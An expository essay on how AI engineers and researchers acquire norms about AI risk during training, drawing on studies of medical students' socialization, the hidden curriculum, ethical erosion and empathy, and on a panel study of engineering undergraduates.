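# How AI engineers and researchers acquire their norms about AI risk during training

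## How professions pass on their norms

Professional socialization is the process by which newcomers take on the skills, values and identity of an occupation. Sociologists developed much of its theory in the 1950s and 1960s by studying medical students. People who enter work on artificial intelligence (AI) go through something similar. Besides programming and statistics, they learn which dangers their colleagues take seriously, who is responsible for dealing with them, and what a junior person risks by raising them. The question here is how they learn this and which institutions teach it. AI risk means any serious harm from AI, from misuse and biased decisions to the loss of human control over advanced systems.

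People usually enter the field through a degree in computer science or a neighbouring subject, a period in a university research group, an internship, and then a job, though many skip a step. None of these steps requires a licence or an oath, whereas medicine has both. Freidson, in *Medical Personnel*, traces much of the medical profession's strength to its state-licensed monopoly over admitting patients to hospital and prescribing drugs. Bloom's 1965 review, *The Sociology of Medical Education*, notes that new medical graduates take the Hippocratic oath as a ritual of entry. A licensing body can at least require that every doctor be taught the same stated duties. AI has no such body, so what trainees hear about risk depends a good deal on which supervisor, course and employer they happen to get.

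### Norms, opinions and two kinds of worry

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do or take seriously, and it can differ from any one member's opinion. A doctoral student may think that advanced AI could escape human control but know that nobody in her research group would write that in a paper. A survey that asks how likely she thinks this danger is records her opinion. To find the norm, a researcher has to ask how she expects colleagues to react to someone who raises the danger, or watch what happens when someone does.

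A profession's norms can differ from its members' own opinions, and each can influence the other. Vaidyanathan (2015), in *Professional Socialization in Medicine*, describes medical students who believe that their own values, for example about empathy, conflict with those of their peers and superiors. That belief may weaken the students' commitment. They may then discourage others from voicing the same values, which makes the original belief more accurate. Vaidyanathan cites research for the perceived gap but suggests the weakening only as a possibility. If it does happen, a group could stop voicing a worry that most of its members share.

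There are also different kinds of worry about AI. Some concern harm from the way people use it, such as when a fraudster clones a voice or an employer relies on a hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women. Alignment concerns are that AI systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that people may fail to correct them. A trainee can take biased hiring tools very seriously and regard alignment as a distraction, or the reverse, and may have learned the two attitudes in different places. A study of how students feel about bias therefore gives little information about how they feel about alignment.

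### Two theories of what training does

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, defined socialization as the processes by which people "selectively acquire" the values, attitudes, skills and knowledge current in a group they belong to or want to join. *The Student-Physician* (Merton, 1957) collected the Columbia studies of medical students that applied this idea. The Columbia team saw the medical school as part of the medical profession, responsible for passing on the profession's values as well as its techniques. In their account, faculty treat students as junior colleagues. Students meet patients, get used to the limits of medical knowledge, and come to think of themselves as doctors. One contributor, Mary Jean Huntington, asked students how they had thought of themselves when they last dealt with a patient. Students further along in school were more likely to answer "as a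 doctor". Another, Renée Fox, argued that medical school trains students to live with uncertainty, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Howard Becker, Blanche Geer, Everett Hughes and Anselm Strauss (1961) rejected this picture in *Boys in White*, their field study of the University of Kansas medical school. They treated it as a school, where students face more material than anyone could learn and teachers who can fail them, have no real responsibility for patients, and work out together how to get through. Kansas students, they write, "do not take on a professional role while they are students", because the system gives them no chance to (quoted in Bloom). On this view, what looks like new values is mostly situational adjustment, in which people adopt the outlook that their present setting rewards without any lasting change in what they care about.

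The theories also differ on the role of classmates. In the Columbia studies, students passed on norms they shared with the faculty and kept each other in line. At Kansas, students appeared co-operative to the faculty and voiced their criticism only to each other. This difference is easy to look for in an AI laboratory by comparing how doctoral students talk about risk with and without their supervisor in the room. The Columbia account fits them if they talk the same way in both cases, and the Kansas account fits if they don't.

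Merton's team and Becker's team disagree most sharply about what happens after training. Suppose a student learns in a careful research group to write down every way a model might fail, then joins a company that releases something new each week. If Merton's team is right, she will keep the habit, or at least feel uneasy about dropping it. If Becker's team is right, she will soon work much as her new colleagues do, because the setting that rewarded the habit is gone. On Becker's account, a student who kept quiet about alignment in a group that laughed at it should likewise start speaking about it once he joins an employer that takes it seriously.

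In an early study, Osler Peterson and colleagues had a team made up mostly of internal medicine specialists watch general practitioners at work in North Carolina, and compared the quality of their practice with their medical school records. Bloom reports that among doctors aged 28 to 35, those who had done better at school practised better. Past 35 the relationship essentially disappeared, because the weaker students seemed to have improved with years in practice and the stronger ones to have declined. This seems to give Becker limited support, since the workplace appears to take over from the school, but Peterson's team measured clinical competence and not ethical norms. It also compared doctors of different ages instead of following the same doctors over time, and the older ones had gone to medical school in an earlier period. Freidson reviewed the few systematic studies of medical practice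 and found at best a very weak link between a doctor's education and later performance. He thought that the organization of the workplace matters more, though he called the evidence "scanty and poor".

Evidence from Columbia itself also weakens Merton's side. David Caplovitz's 1961 dissertation there examined which students the faculty thought most promising and which teachers the students admired. Both groups judged each other on knowledge and skill, and hardly at all on values. A school that pays so little attention to whether people hold a profession's values is unlikely to be working hard to transmit them, though students might still pick them up without being judged on them. On the other side, even the students Becker studied adopted two values from their teachers, personal responsibility for patients and trust in first-hand experience.

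Bloom argued that both teams had described something real. Kansas was a state-supported school with a traditional curriculum, while Cornell, where the Columbia team did most of its work, was a private school experimenting with how it taught. Becker and colleagues disagreed and held that Kansas was typical, but Bloom cites a study of 14 medical schools that found marked differences in their prevailing values. If Bloom is right, it makes more sense to ask which kinds of setting produce lasting change than which theory is true. Training in AI includes both kinds of setting. A doctoral student whose name goes on papers from the first year is close to being a junior colleague, while an intern with twelve weeks to earn a job offer is more like the Kansas students.

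### The hidden curriculum

Merton's and Becker's teams agreed that students learn a good deal that no lecturer sets out to teach them. The term for this, the "hidden curriculum", came from research on young children. In *The Daily Grind*, a chapter from a book first published in 1968, Jackson (1974) described American elementary classrooms, where a child spends around seven thousand hours before junior high school. Jackson argued that besides spelling and arithmetic, the child has to learn to cope with "crowds, praise, and power". A teacher who praises a right answer is also rewarding the pupil for waiting to be called on and for not copying from a neighbour. Teachers seldom get angry about wrong answers, but they do get angry about lateness, noise and giggling.

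Pupils learn how the classroom's reward system works and use that knowledge, mostly by doing as the teacher asks. Nearly all of them also pretend some of the time, by looking interested in a discussion or raising a hand to claim falsely that they finished their homework. A few stop caring about the teacher's judgment. The pupils Jackson describes can know the rules of the classroom without believing in them, and Becker's team thought the same of medical students.

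The hidden curriculum is what students learn from how an institution grades, rewards, funds and behaves, as distinct from the formal curriculum, which is what the institution says it teaches. Jackson wrote about schools, and Martin (1976) extended the idea to organized programmes elsewhere, such as summer camps and basic military training. A company internship fits that description well, while a research group fits it more loosely because much of its teaching happens in the course of other work.

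The idea of a hidden curriculum reached medicine through an argument about ethics classes. Many people inside and outside the profession wanted medical schools to teach more ethics. Hafferty and Franks (1994), in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, replied that all of medical education is moral training, that ethics classes are a small part of it, and that most of what forms a doctor's professional identity lies outside the formal curriculum. Hafferty (1998), in *Beyond curriculum reform*, divided medical training into formal, informal and hidden layers, and suggested looking for the hidden layer in an institution's policies, evaluation methods, resource decisions and slang.

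*The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in “On Doctoring” Courses* (Hafferty, Gaufberg and O’Donnell, 2015) distinguishes the informal layer from the hidden one, which people often confuse. A student learns informally when a nurse shows them the workaround everyone uses to move a patient instead of the method the hospital's rules prescribe. Such lessons are unscripted and pass from person to person, but everybody concerned knows about them. The hidden layer consists of lessons about norms and values that are built into the organization's structure and routines. Nobody explicitly intends to teach these lessons, and insiders have mostly stopped noticing them. Hafferty and colleagues add the null curriculum, which is what students conclude from what is left unsaid. For example, they may decide that a subject does not matter if no teacher ever mentions it.

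On this account, newcomers are an institution's best observers because they arrive as strangers and notice its inconsistencies. They lose this ability as the place becomes normal to them. For research on how AI engineers and researchers are trained, this means that a professor with twenty years in the field may be unable to report the lessons that a first-year student picked up last month.

Some evidence suggests that medical students judge how much a subject matters from how their schools treat it. *Medical Ethics Education and the Hidden Curriculum*, a master's thesis by Board (2022), draws on a 2004 survey of medical schools in the United States and Canada. Ethics received an average of 29 hours in the curriculum, and between 21 and 45 per cent of the directors of core clinical placements said that their placements included no formal ethics teaching. Board concludes that students think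 ethics has little to do with practising medicine, but this is an inference, not a survey finding. Hafferty and colleagues offer more direct evidence from students' comments on an online forum about courses on how to deal with patients. One student complained that the course took time from science lectures. Another recalled an instructor who began every other sentence with "I know this is common sense but". People who post on forums are not a representative sample, so the comments show that some students draw such lessons, but not how many. A hidden curriculum can also support the formal one, as when students see senior doctors admit their mistakes.

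### Learning at the edge of a group

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger (1991) started from the work that trainees do, rather than the messages they pick up through the hidden curriculum. Their central idea was legitimate peripheral participation. In a passage that New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* reproduces, they write that learners "inevitably participate in communities of practitioners" and that mastery requires them to move toward full participation. Newcomers start with simple, low-risk tasks that the group needs done, and learn its vocabulary and ways of organizing work by doing them. They later take on more central tasks. Established members control how quickly that happens by deciding which tasks a newcomer may do.

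Newcomers to an AI laboratory might start by cleaning data, rerunning an older model for comparison, or preparing charts for someone else's paper. Through this work, they learn what counts as a result and which failures are worth investigating. They can also acquire a view about risk without anyone stating one. If testing a model for dangerous behaviour is among their first jobs, they will tend to regard it as an ordinary part of building models. They may come to see it as someone else's responsibility, however much they respect it, if a separate team does the testing in another building.

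Lave and Wenger's account implies that two trainees who join the same group in the same month, with the same supervisor and handbook, should come away with different norms if the group gives them different work. The older theories do not suggest this test. The account is less helpful on the dispute between Merton and Becker. A full member of one group has to start again near the edge of the next, and it remains unclear how much of the old outlook survives the move.

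### A research group and its handbook

An invented example shows how the layers fit together. Twelve people in a university research group train language models. The group's handbook has a page on responsibility, with a warning about biased data and a request that members think about misuse before releasing anything. At the weekly meeting, they discuss only benchmark scores, which are models' results on standard tests.

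A newcomer to a research group learns its formal norms from a page on responsibility, which she reads in her first week. She learns the informal norms from what people tell her. For example, an older student might advise her to write the paragraph on social impact the night before the deadline because reviewers skim it, and everyone in the group knows that people do this.

Hafferty looks for the hidden curriculum in policies, evaluation, resource allocation and slang. Suppose a trainee joins an AI research group that requires every paper to include a comparison with the best published model but has no policy on misuse. Her supervisor evaluates people by asking each of them for a score. Computing time, the group's scarcest resource, goes to whichever project seems likely to raise a score, so a student who wants to study whether a model resists correction runs her experiments at night on whatever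 machines are free. In the group's slang, "solid" means a higher score and "philosophy" means any question about where the technology is going. The trainee could easily conclude that risk is unimportant, even though no one in the group has decided this, and two years later she may not remember drawing that conclusion.

The handbook does not mention alignment. The trainee can see that what the group does about bias and misuse differs from what it says, but she hears nothing about alignment, which belongs to the null curriculum, the subjects that a program leaves out. She might finish her degree without learning whether her colleagues had considered alignment and dismissed it or had never thought about it.

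The meetings alone do not prove any of this, because the group may review misuse in a separate session before each release, and everyone may know it. Hafferty and colleagues treat the difference between teaching and learning as a basic principle, so a researcher who wants to know what trainees concluded has to ask them. A hidden curriculum could also teach newcomers to sound worried. For example, a group that studies catastrophic risk might invite disagreement in its handbook but give the best projects to the members who express the most alarm.

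### Three explanations for one difference

Suppose a survey of the benchmark group finds its fifth-year students less concerned about alignment than its first-year students. That result would have at least three possible explanations, so it would not be enough to show that the group had trained the concern out of them.

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned change | The students came to hold different values or beliefs, and will keep them | The same people change during training and stay changed after they leave |
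| Situational adjustment | The students took on the outlook that the group rewards, for as long as they are in it | The same people change during training and change again when their setting does |
| Selection | No individual changed; different people joined, stayed or left | Individuals give steady answers over time, while the make-up of the group shifts |

Researchers cannot separate selection, learned change and situational adjustment with a cross-sectional survey, which questions different people once. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can separate selection from the other two if the researchers keep track of those who drop out. Separating learned change from situational adjustment takes longer, because the researchers have to follow people into their next job. Even then, someone who has adjusted to a group that cares only about scores may choose a similar employer,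 and his outlook will look lasting because his setting never really changed.

Scholars have studied the loss of idealism among medical students for decades. Vaidyanathan reports that they still disagree about whether it lasts or fades toward graduation, and that some doubt the measurements because students may interpret the same survey question differently as they gain experience. An AI student's understanding of "risk" or "control" could similarly change between the first year and the fifth.

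The explanations can also be true together, sometimes because of a single remark. One medical student told Vaidyanathan about asking a physician who was giving a bioethics talk how he balanced work and family. The physician answered that anyone asking such questions might want to rethink going into medicine. If a student takes that advice and leaves, the remark has filtered out someone with that concern. If the student stays and comes to agree, the student's values have changed, while a student who stays but never asks again has adjusted their behavior. A supervisor in AI who tells a student that people with worries like hers usually end up in policy could have all of these effects.

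### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

None of the three explanations shows whether the trainees' beliefs about AI risk are correct. Medical students learn that blood circulates from teachers who grade them and peers they want to impress, and what they learn is still true. A researcher who dismisses alignment concerns because everyone in his laboratory did may be right, and so may one who came to fear AI through a student reading group, where sharing that fear also brought her friends and a fellowship. Anyone who wants to refute either of them has to address the arguments about AI, rather than explain how they came to their views.

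How researchers came to hold an opinion affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a thousand researchers each examined a question and reached the same answer, their agreement would be strong evidence. If most of them adopted the answer from a few dozen supervisors, their agreement is much weaker evidence, closer in weight to the judgement of those few dozen. If a laboratory's students would have come to hold the same opinion whatever the facts were, the fact that they hold it gives an outsider no reason to believe either the opinion or its opposite.

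## Medical students and ethical erosion

Ethical erosion is the weakening of trainees' ethical principles or conduct during training. In medicine, most of the worry concerns the clinical years, when students work on hospital wards as clerks. Clerks examine patients and write notes as the most junior members of a team, and senior doctors on that team grade their work.

### What clerks in Pennsylvania reported

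*Do Clinical Clerks Suffer Ethical Erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) reports on an anonymous survey mailed in 1992–93 to all 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of these, 665 (36 per cent) replied.

Ninety-eight per cent of respondents had heard doctors speak of patients in derogatory terms. Sixty-one per cent had seen other members of their team do something they believed was unethical, and 54 per cent of these witnesses, about a third of all respondents, felt like accomplices. Fifty-eight per cent had themselves done something they thought unethical, and 52 per cent had misled a patient. Eighty per cent reported at least one of the two, so 22 per cent had misled a patient without reporting that they had done anything unethical. Some of them may have had a good reason, such as sparing a frightened person bad news until a senior doctor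 arrived, while others may already have stopped thinking of it as wrong.

Sixty-seven per cent of the students had felt bad or guilty about something they did as clinical clerks, and 62 per cent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had been eroded or lost.

That figure needs care, first because most students who received the questionnaire didn't reply. Sixty-two per cent of the 665 who did is about 412 students, or 22 per cent of everyone who received it. The true share would be 22 per cent if all the students who didn't reply had kept their principles intact, and 86 per cent if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether troubled students were more or less inclined to reply than others.

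Students' reports of erosion are also hard to interpret. To say that she has lost a principle, a student has to remember it and still think it mattered. A student whose standards had changed might look back on the old ones as naive and report no loss. The 62 per cent may therefore consist largely of students who had fallen short of a standard they still held. Feudtner and colleagues questioned each student only once, late in training, so they had to rely on students' memories of what they used to believe.

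### What an odds ratio of 2.25 means

Feudtner and colleagues then looked for factors associated with unethical conduct and with ethical erosion, holding other factors constant. Students who had witnessed unethical behaviour were more likely to have acted unethically themselves, either for fear of a poor evaluation (odds ratio 1.37) or to fit in with the team (1.45). Students who had acted unethically for fear of a poor evaluation (2.25) or to fit in (1.78) were more likely to report that their principles had eroded. Feudtner and colleagues describe these last two groups as "twice as likely" to report erosion, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio.

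The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50 students in 100 report erosion, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises those odds to 2.25, which means that about 69 per cent of students report erosion (2.25 divided by 3.25), whereas doubling 50 per cent would give 100 per cent. The ratio of 1.78 raises the same baseline to 64 per cent. An odds ratio is close to "times as likely" only for rare events. From a baseline of 10 per cent, for example, a ratio of 2.25 gives 20 per cent, or twice the baseline.

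In this survey, 62 per cent of students reported erosion. Students who had acted unethically out of fear were roughly a quarter to a half more likely to report it than those who had not, a link worth taking seriously but weaker than "twice as likely" suggests. This estimate follows from the overall figure, which must lie between the shares for the two groups. With an odds ratio of 2.25, the share among students who had not acted unethically out of fear must be between 42 and 62 per cent. The estimate is approximate because it ignores the adjustment for other factors and because the odds ratio is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.47 to 3.45. If half of the students who had not acted this way reported erosion, that interval would put the share among those who had at between 60 and 78 per cent.

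### How a junior comes to accept a breach

These associations fit a process that other researchers have described in more detail. It starts when a student sees a senior break a standard the student holds, such as speaking of patients with respect. This happens often on the wards. The 68 clerks who reported lapses in *Formation of medical student professional identity* listed 2,179, about 32 each. That average leaves out clerks who saw no lapses, so it overstates what a typical student sees. Arrogance was the most frequent lapse, and the students attributed 55 per cent of it to the physicians who taught them.

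The student then has to weigh the consequences of protesting. The senior will grade her, teach her, and decide which procedures she may try. *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* opens with one such moment in an Iranian hospital. The author, then an intern, was writing up an elderly patient's results when the ward resident came in, looked at the woman with contempt and called her by a nickname about her weight. The intern was furious but kept quiet to protect a friendly relationship with the resident. As a first-year student, the author had objected aloud to a superior's conduct, and was still proud of it. The contrast between the two occasions later troubled the author.

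Students who stay silent about an ethical problem may still recognise it. In *Moving beyond the theoretical*, Stites, Clapp and colleagues ran focus groups with third- and fourth-year students, who understood ethical theory well and readily noticed ethical problems on the wards, but consistently felt unable to act on them from their position in the hierarchy. The students in *Exploring Professionalism Dilemma and Moral Distress through Medical Students’ Eyes* were also reluctant to react strongly to unprofessional behaviour, even when it distressed them.

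Some breaches require the student to take part, not just stay silent. In *Ethical dilemma of identity disclosure faced by medical students in clinical clerkships*, a Chinese study of clerks at several hospitals, 41 per cent said that their supervisors introduced them to patients as "doctor". A clerk who corrects this has to contradict her grader in front of a patient. Being honest can also mean that she gets less practice, because patients had refused to let nearly 40 per cent of the clerks carry out a procedure in the previous six months. Seventy-one per cent were vague about being students unless somebody asked.

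In the last step, the student revises the standard she has broken. She feels bad, and she can feel better by deciding that the standard was unrealistic, that all clerks do this, or that the patient came to no harm. She then has less to feel bad about next time. This step would turn a compromise into erosion, but it has the least evidence. Feudtner and colleagues found that students who reported acting unethically were more likely to report erosion, but both reports came from the same questionnaire. Someone who already had loose principles might join in more easily, and a student in a remorseful mood might be more likely to report both.

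Students describe something like this last step in interviews. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* (Howick, Dudko and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 qualitative studies with 771 students. The students spoke of becoming cynical, desensitised or distant in response to heavy workloads and, sometimes, poor role models. Because the review included only studies of why empathy changes, it helps explain any decline but cannot establish that there is one. The reviewers had concerns about bias in all but one of the studies.

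### The fate of idealism at Kansas

If students revise their standards under pressure, it matters whether the new standards outlast the pressure. Howard Becker and Blanche Geer studied this question in *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School*, a 1958 article from the Kansas fieldwork that later produced *Boys in White*. In *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, Becker (1993) recalls moving to Kansas City in the autumn of 1955 with little plan beyond "hanging around with the students" and going to their classes.

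Becker and Geer found that students arrived with high but vague ideals about helping people. During the first year, they gave up trying to learn everything that might help a future patient and started working out what the faculty would test them on. In the clinical years, they judged patients partly by what they could learn from them. They used the word "crocks" for patients who had many complaints but no disease that anyone could find. These patients took up time and taught the students nothing. An outsider hearing this talk would have thought the students were cynical.

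Becker and Geer attributed the students' cynicism to their situation. As graduation approached and students began to imagine having patients of their own, they talked about idealistic concerns again, in a more informed and practical way than before. In *Making the Grade Revisited*, Becker later compared the students' shared ways of coping with the faculty to the cultures that prisoners and colonized peoples develop.

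This is the clearest description of situational adjustment in the medical literature, and it suggests that a survey of third-year clerks would reach students near their lowest point. But the fieldwork began in 1955 and the article appeared in 1958, so Becker and Geer cannot have followed one class through all four years. Conversations among students close to graduation also cannot show how they later behaved as doctors, when they had their own patients, a full schedule and nobody grading them.

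### Asking the same students twice

Some of the more convincing evidence for erosion comes from a survey of more than 2,600 students at five Philadelphia medical schools. Researchers asked them how important it is to tell patients that they are dealing with a student, and put similar questions to 100 patients. Students and patients gave almost the same answers about patients who are awake and not having surgery. For surgery under anaesthetic, knowing the student's role mattered much more to patients than to students, and less to students with clinical experience than to those without it.

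Because the survey was cross-sectional, the older students might have differed from the younger ones from the start. The researchers therefore returned to one school after two years. Seventy-four students, half of those approached, answered again, and as fourth-years they placed significantly less importance on telling patients than the same class had before. This makes selection a less likely explanation, though it remains possible given the low response rate. The patients' answers also show that the students were moving away from what patients wanted, rather than just dropping a rule nobody cared about.

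The evidence on moral reasoning is weaker. A team at the University of Sherbrooke gave entering medical students the Moral Judgment Interview, which presents dilemmas and scores how students justify their conclusions, whatever those conclusions are. Justifications based on avoiding punishment score low, and those based on the interests of society score high. Of 92 students, 54 completed the interview both at entry and at the end of the third year. Their average stage of reasoning barely changed (3.46, then 3.48), but a finer score that weights all of a student's answers fell from 348 to 330, a drop that would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The team had expected scores to rise, as they usually do with age and university study, and asked whether a hidden curriculum was holding the students back.

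Merril Pauls, who taught emergency medicine and bioethics at Dalhousie University, wrote to the journal to object that a fall of 18 points out of 450 might mean very little. Pauls also noted that students who began with low scores improved, and found it odd that the most morally mature students should suffer most from medical school. Regression to the mean could explain both results. The Sherbrooke team reported almost no correlation between students' first scores and their third-year scores (−0.07). When first scores predict later ones so poorly, high scorers tend to fall toward the average and low scorers tend to rise toward it, whatever happened in between. This would produce the "levelling" that the team attributed to medical school. It does not explain the drop in the overall average, but without a comparison group of students in other subjects, nobody can say that medical training caused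 that drop.

*Helping medical students to acquire a deeper understanding of truth-telling* reports that students' attitudes to honesty stayed stable through their training. It also raises the possibility that how students think about telling the truth changes in ways that questionnaires miss.

### The argument about empathy

Most of the later research concerns empathy, partly because researchers can measure it with short questionnaires. The most common is the Jefferson scale, on which students rate 20 statements about caring for patients from 1 to 7. *The devil is in the third year* (Hojat et al., 2009) used it to follow 456 students who entered Jefferson Medical College in 2002 and 2004. The students completed it on orientation day and at the end of each year. Their scores held steady for two years, fell significantly by the end of the third, the year they began substantial clinical work,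 and stayed low until graduation. The decline was similar for men and women, and for students planning to enter different specialties.

Only 121 students identified themselves on all five occasions, which allowed Hojat and colleagues to match their answers over time. Their empathy scores fell in much the same way as the other students' scores, so the fall was probably not due to empathetic students dropping out of the study, although 121 is barely a quarter of the original group. It is unclear whether the change was permanent, since the students were still in hospital training when they last answered.

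Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, reexamined 11 studies published between 2000 and 2008. They first converted total scores back to the average rating per statement, because adding up the answers to many statements makes small shifts look large. The changes ranged from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 0.5 on five-, seven- or nine-point scales, with an average fall of about 0.2.

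Colliver and colleagues also noted that in the four studies that gave response rates by year, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and last years, and that higher empathy ratings tended to go with higher response rates. Nonresponse could have biased the results in either direction. The true decline in empathy was larger than measured if burned-out students stopped answering, but smaller if the missing students were empathetic people who saw no point in saying so again.

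Their last objection was that students rated themselves. As far as Colliver and colleagues knew, nobody had checked the scales against patients' opinions of their doctors. Two of the questionnaires correlated at only about 0.4, so they share roughly a sixth of their variation and can hardly be measuring the same thing. A student might also rate herself lower because she felt unprepared for new responsibilities, which has little to do with how she treats patients.

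The self-report objection has held up well. At the University of Navarra in Spain, actors playing patients rated students who had taken a new professionalism programme as more empathetic than an earlier class without it, yet the two classes rated themselves the same. The objection about size is less decisive. Nearly all medical students agree with statements in favour of empathy, so their scores bunch together, and a fall of a fifth of a step can be large relative to the differences between students. Among students at Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, it would equal about a third of a standard deviation, though nobody knows whether a patient would notice it.

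### Where the empathy dispute stands

In *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues reviewed research on students and residents published up to January 2010 and concluded that empathy declines. At almost the same time, Colliver and colleagues concluded that it hardly declines. Both reviews can be right about their material, because ten studies may all find a decline even if the average decline is small.

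The direction of change in medical students' empathy has since become less clear. According to Howick and colleagues, 10 of the 11 student studies in a 2011 review found a decline, while a 2020 review of 30 studies counted 14 declines, 4 increases, 6 with no change and 6 with mixed results. *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts about 60 studies from 1998 to 2019, of which 27 found a decline, 20 found no change and 13 found an increase. Declines were more common among the 13 studies that followed students over time. Ten of those found a decline, two found no change, and the one that found an increase lasted only a year.

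*Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays*, a large recent study, draws on 3,224 questionnaires from 1,667 students at the University of Lausanne between 2021 and 2023. Instead of declining, scores on the Jefferson scale rose until the fourth of the six years and then levelled off. The students also improved steadily on a test in which they watched 42 short clips of actors and named the emotion in each. Students can't do well on this test by describing themselves kindly, but they can recognize fear in a face without caring about it.

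Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, also found a rise in empathy scores among students at Navarra who took a professionalism programme that included workshops and written reflections. Only 36 per cent of those who started completed the Jefferson empathy scale all four times, and the study had no comparison group. Part of the increase came during the third year, before the workshops started, so the programme can't explain all of it.

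The Fudan study by Li and colleagues found a steep decline on the Jefferson scale over five years and no change on a more general measure of empathy. They took this to mean that training affects how students relate to patients but not their character. This reading fits the idea of situational adjustment, but the decline depends heavily on how they calculated it. Their model compares first- and fifth-year students of the same age and includes a separate age effect, with older students scoring higher. Because students get older as they advance, both effects apply. Together they imply that a student who entered at 19 or younger would score about 6 points lower on reaching the fifth year at 22, and about the same as at the start on reaching it at 23.

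| Study and comparison | Change in Jefferson total | Change per statement (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Díez and colleagues, same students, first to sixth year | +7.2 | +0.36 |
| Li and colleagues, first to fifth year, age held constant | −11.6 | −0.58 |
| Li and colleagues, reaching fifth year at 22 | −5.9 | −0.30 |
| Li and colleagues, reaching fifth year at 23 | +0.7 | +0.04 |

Larger samples haven't settled whether empathy declines during medical school. The Hospitalist (2020) describes a survey of more than 10,000 students at American osteopathic schools that suggests it does, but the survey compared students in different years instead of following the same students over time. *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?* (Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues, 2024) used the same design at Leicester and found that clinical students scored only 1.8 points lower than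 preclinical students, an average difference of less than a tenth of a step on the response scale for each statement.

*Empathy and Its Predictive Factors in Undergraduate Health Professional Students* followed nursing and other health students and found no overall change in empathy, although almost half the students had gained empathy and almost half had lost it. Some of these changes will be noise in the questionnaire. If the rest are real, a school can strongly affect individual students without changing their average.

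The claim that medical training generally destroys empathy has therefore lost most of its support. Empathy probably declines modestly at some schools and rises at others, and differences in teaching, country and questionnaire may all contribute. The evidence about conduct has weakened much less. A student can recognize a patient's fear and still let her believe that he is a qualified doctor. The rise in empathy in Lausanne gives no reason to doubt that many of the Pennsylvania clerks misled patients, or that the Philadelphia students came to care less about telling patients before anaesthesia who would be in the room.

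### Conditions for a similar pattern in AI training

An AI student can undergo ethical erosion only if she starts with a standard to lose. Medical students arrive knowing that it is wrong to lie to a patient. People who enter AI have similar convictions about some conduct, such as inventing results or releasing a hiring tool that they know rejects qualified women. Few are likely to have an equally settled view of what a researcher owes the public when a model might resist correction. A student who finishes a doctorate indifferent to alignment concerns may never have held a principle that training could erode, because nobody taught her one.

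To be in a similar position to a medical student, an AI trainee would also have to see a breach by someone whose evaluation she depends on. Suppose a supervisor asks a doctoral student to leave out of a paper the test in which their model gave dangerous answers. Her position is in one respect worse than that of a medical student on clinical rotations, who moves between teams and collects many evaluations. She may have the same supervisor for five years and need his recommendation at the end. An experienced engineer whose skills are in demand has more freedom, because she can move to another company and lose less than a medical student who gives up medicine.

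Ethical erosion probably also depends on how often people encounter the behavior. A medical student on clinical rotation may hear contemptuous remarks about patients every day and has many chances to get used to them. An AI company might decide whether to release a model despite a worrying test only twice a year, and a junior employee may not be in the meeting. Similar erosion in AI therefore seems more likely with small, repeated shortcuts, such as using a dataset without checking whether the people in it agreed, than with the rare decisions that carry the most risk.

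AI engineers are also much further from the people their work may harm. A clerk who misleads a patient has to look at her, and the guilt that many clerks reported keeps the old standard in mind. A biased or unsafe model harms strangers, perhaps months later and after other people have changed it, and nobody has yet witnessed the harm from a loss of human control. Engineers who feel less guilt have less need to revise a standard to feel better, but also less to remind them that it exists. The Philadelphia results suggest that distance makes erosion easier, since students and patients disagreed most about unconscious patients. The decline that a later study found among engineering students, who rarely meet the users of what they build, suggests the same.

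For researchers looking for ethical erosion among AI trainees, the Philadelphia design would be a more useful model than the empathy scales. They would ask trainees about one specific act, such as reporting a failed safety test, ask the same question of people the system might affect, and ask the same trainees again two years later. A general scale of "concern about AI risk" would have most of the problems that Colliver and colleagues found in measures of empathy.

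Finally, because medicine is a licensed profession with written duties, a medical student can recognize a breach of them even when she can do nothing about it. Her training also ends at a definite point, after which she answers for her own patients. Becker and Geer saw idealism return as students approached that point. AI work has no equivalent point. A new engineer who has learned to keep quiet in a research group moves on to a company where other people still set the deadlines and judge her work, so speaking up may never become easier.

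## Engineering and computing students followed through their degrees

An American code of ethics for engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and to notify the proper authority if someone overrules their judgement and puts the public in danger. Researchers call this duty public welfare responsibility. American engineers can start work after a four-year degree, so they have to learn it as undergraduates or on the job.

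### Cech's panel

Erin Cech, a sociologist with a first degree in electrical engineering, studied whether undergraduates do learn it. She analysed a panel study of students who started engineering in 2003 at four Massachusetts colleges: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College (a women's college) and Olin College (which teaches only engineering). The students answered a survey every year and again 18 months after graduation. Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010) covered 245 of them, and her *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) covered 326, more than half of them at MIT.

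Both papers track four beliefs. For three of them, students rated how much something matters to a successful career. The fourth, social consciousness, averages how important students personally find improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. The 2010 paper gives these averages:

| Belief | Scale | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
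| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1 to 5 | 4.31 | 4.19 (third year) | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 3.94 (third year) | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 3.55 (third year) | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 1 to 4 | 2.90 | 2.72 (fourth year) | −0.18 |

All four beliefs also declined significantly in the larger sample. The three career ratings together dropped by about 12 per cent of the available range, and social consciousness, measured by the personal questions, dropped by about 6 per cent.

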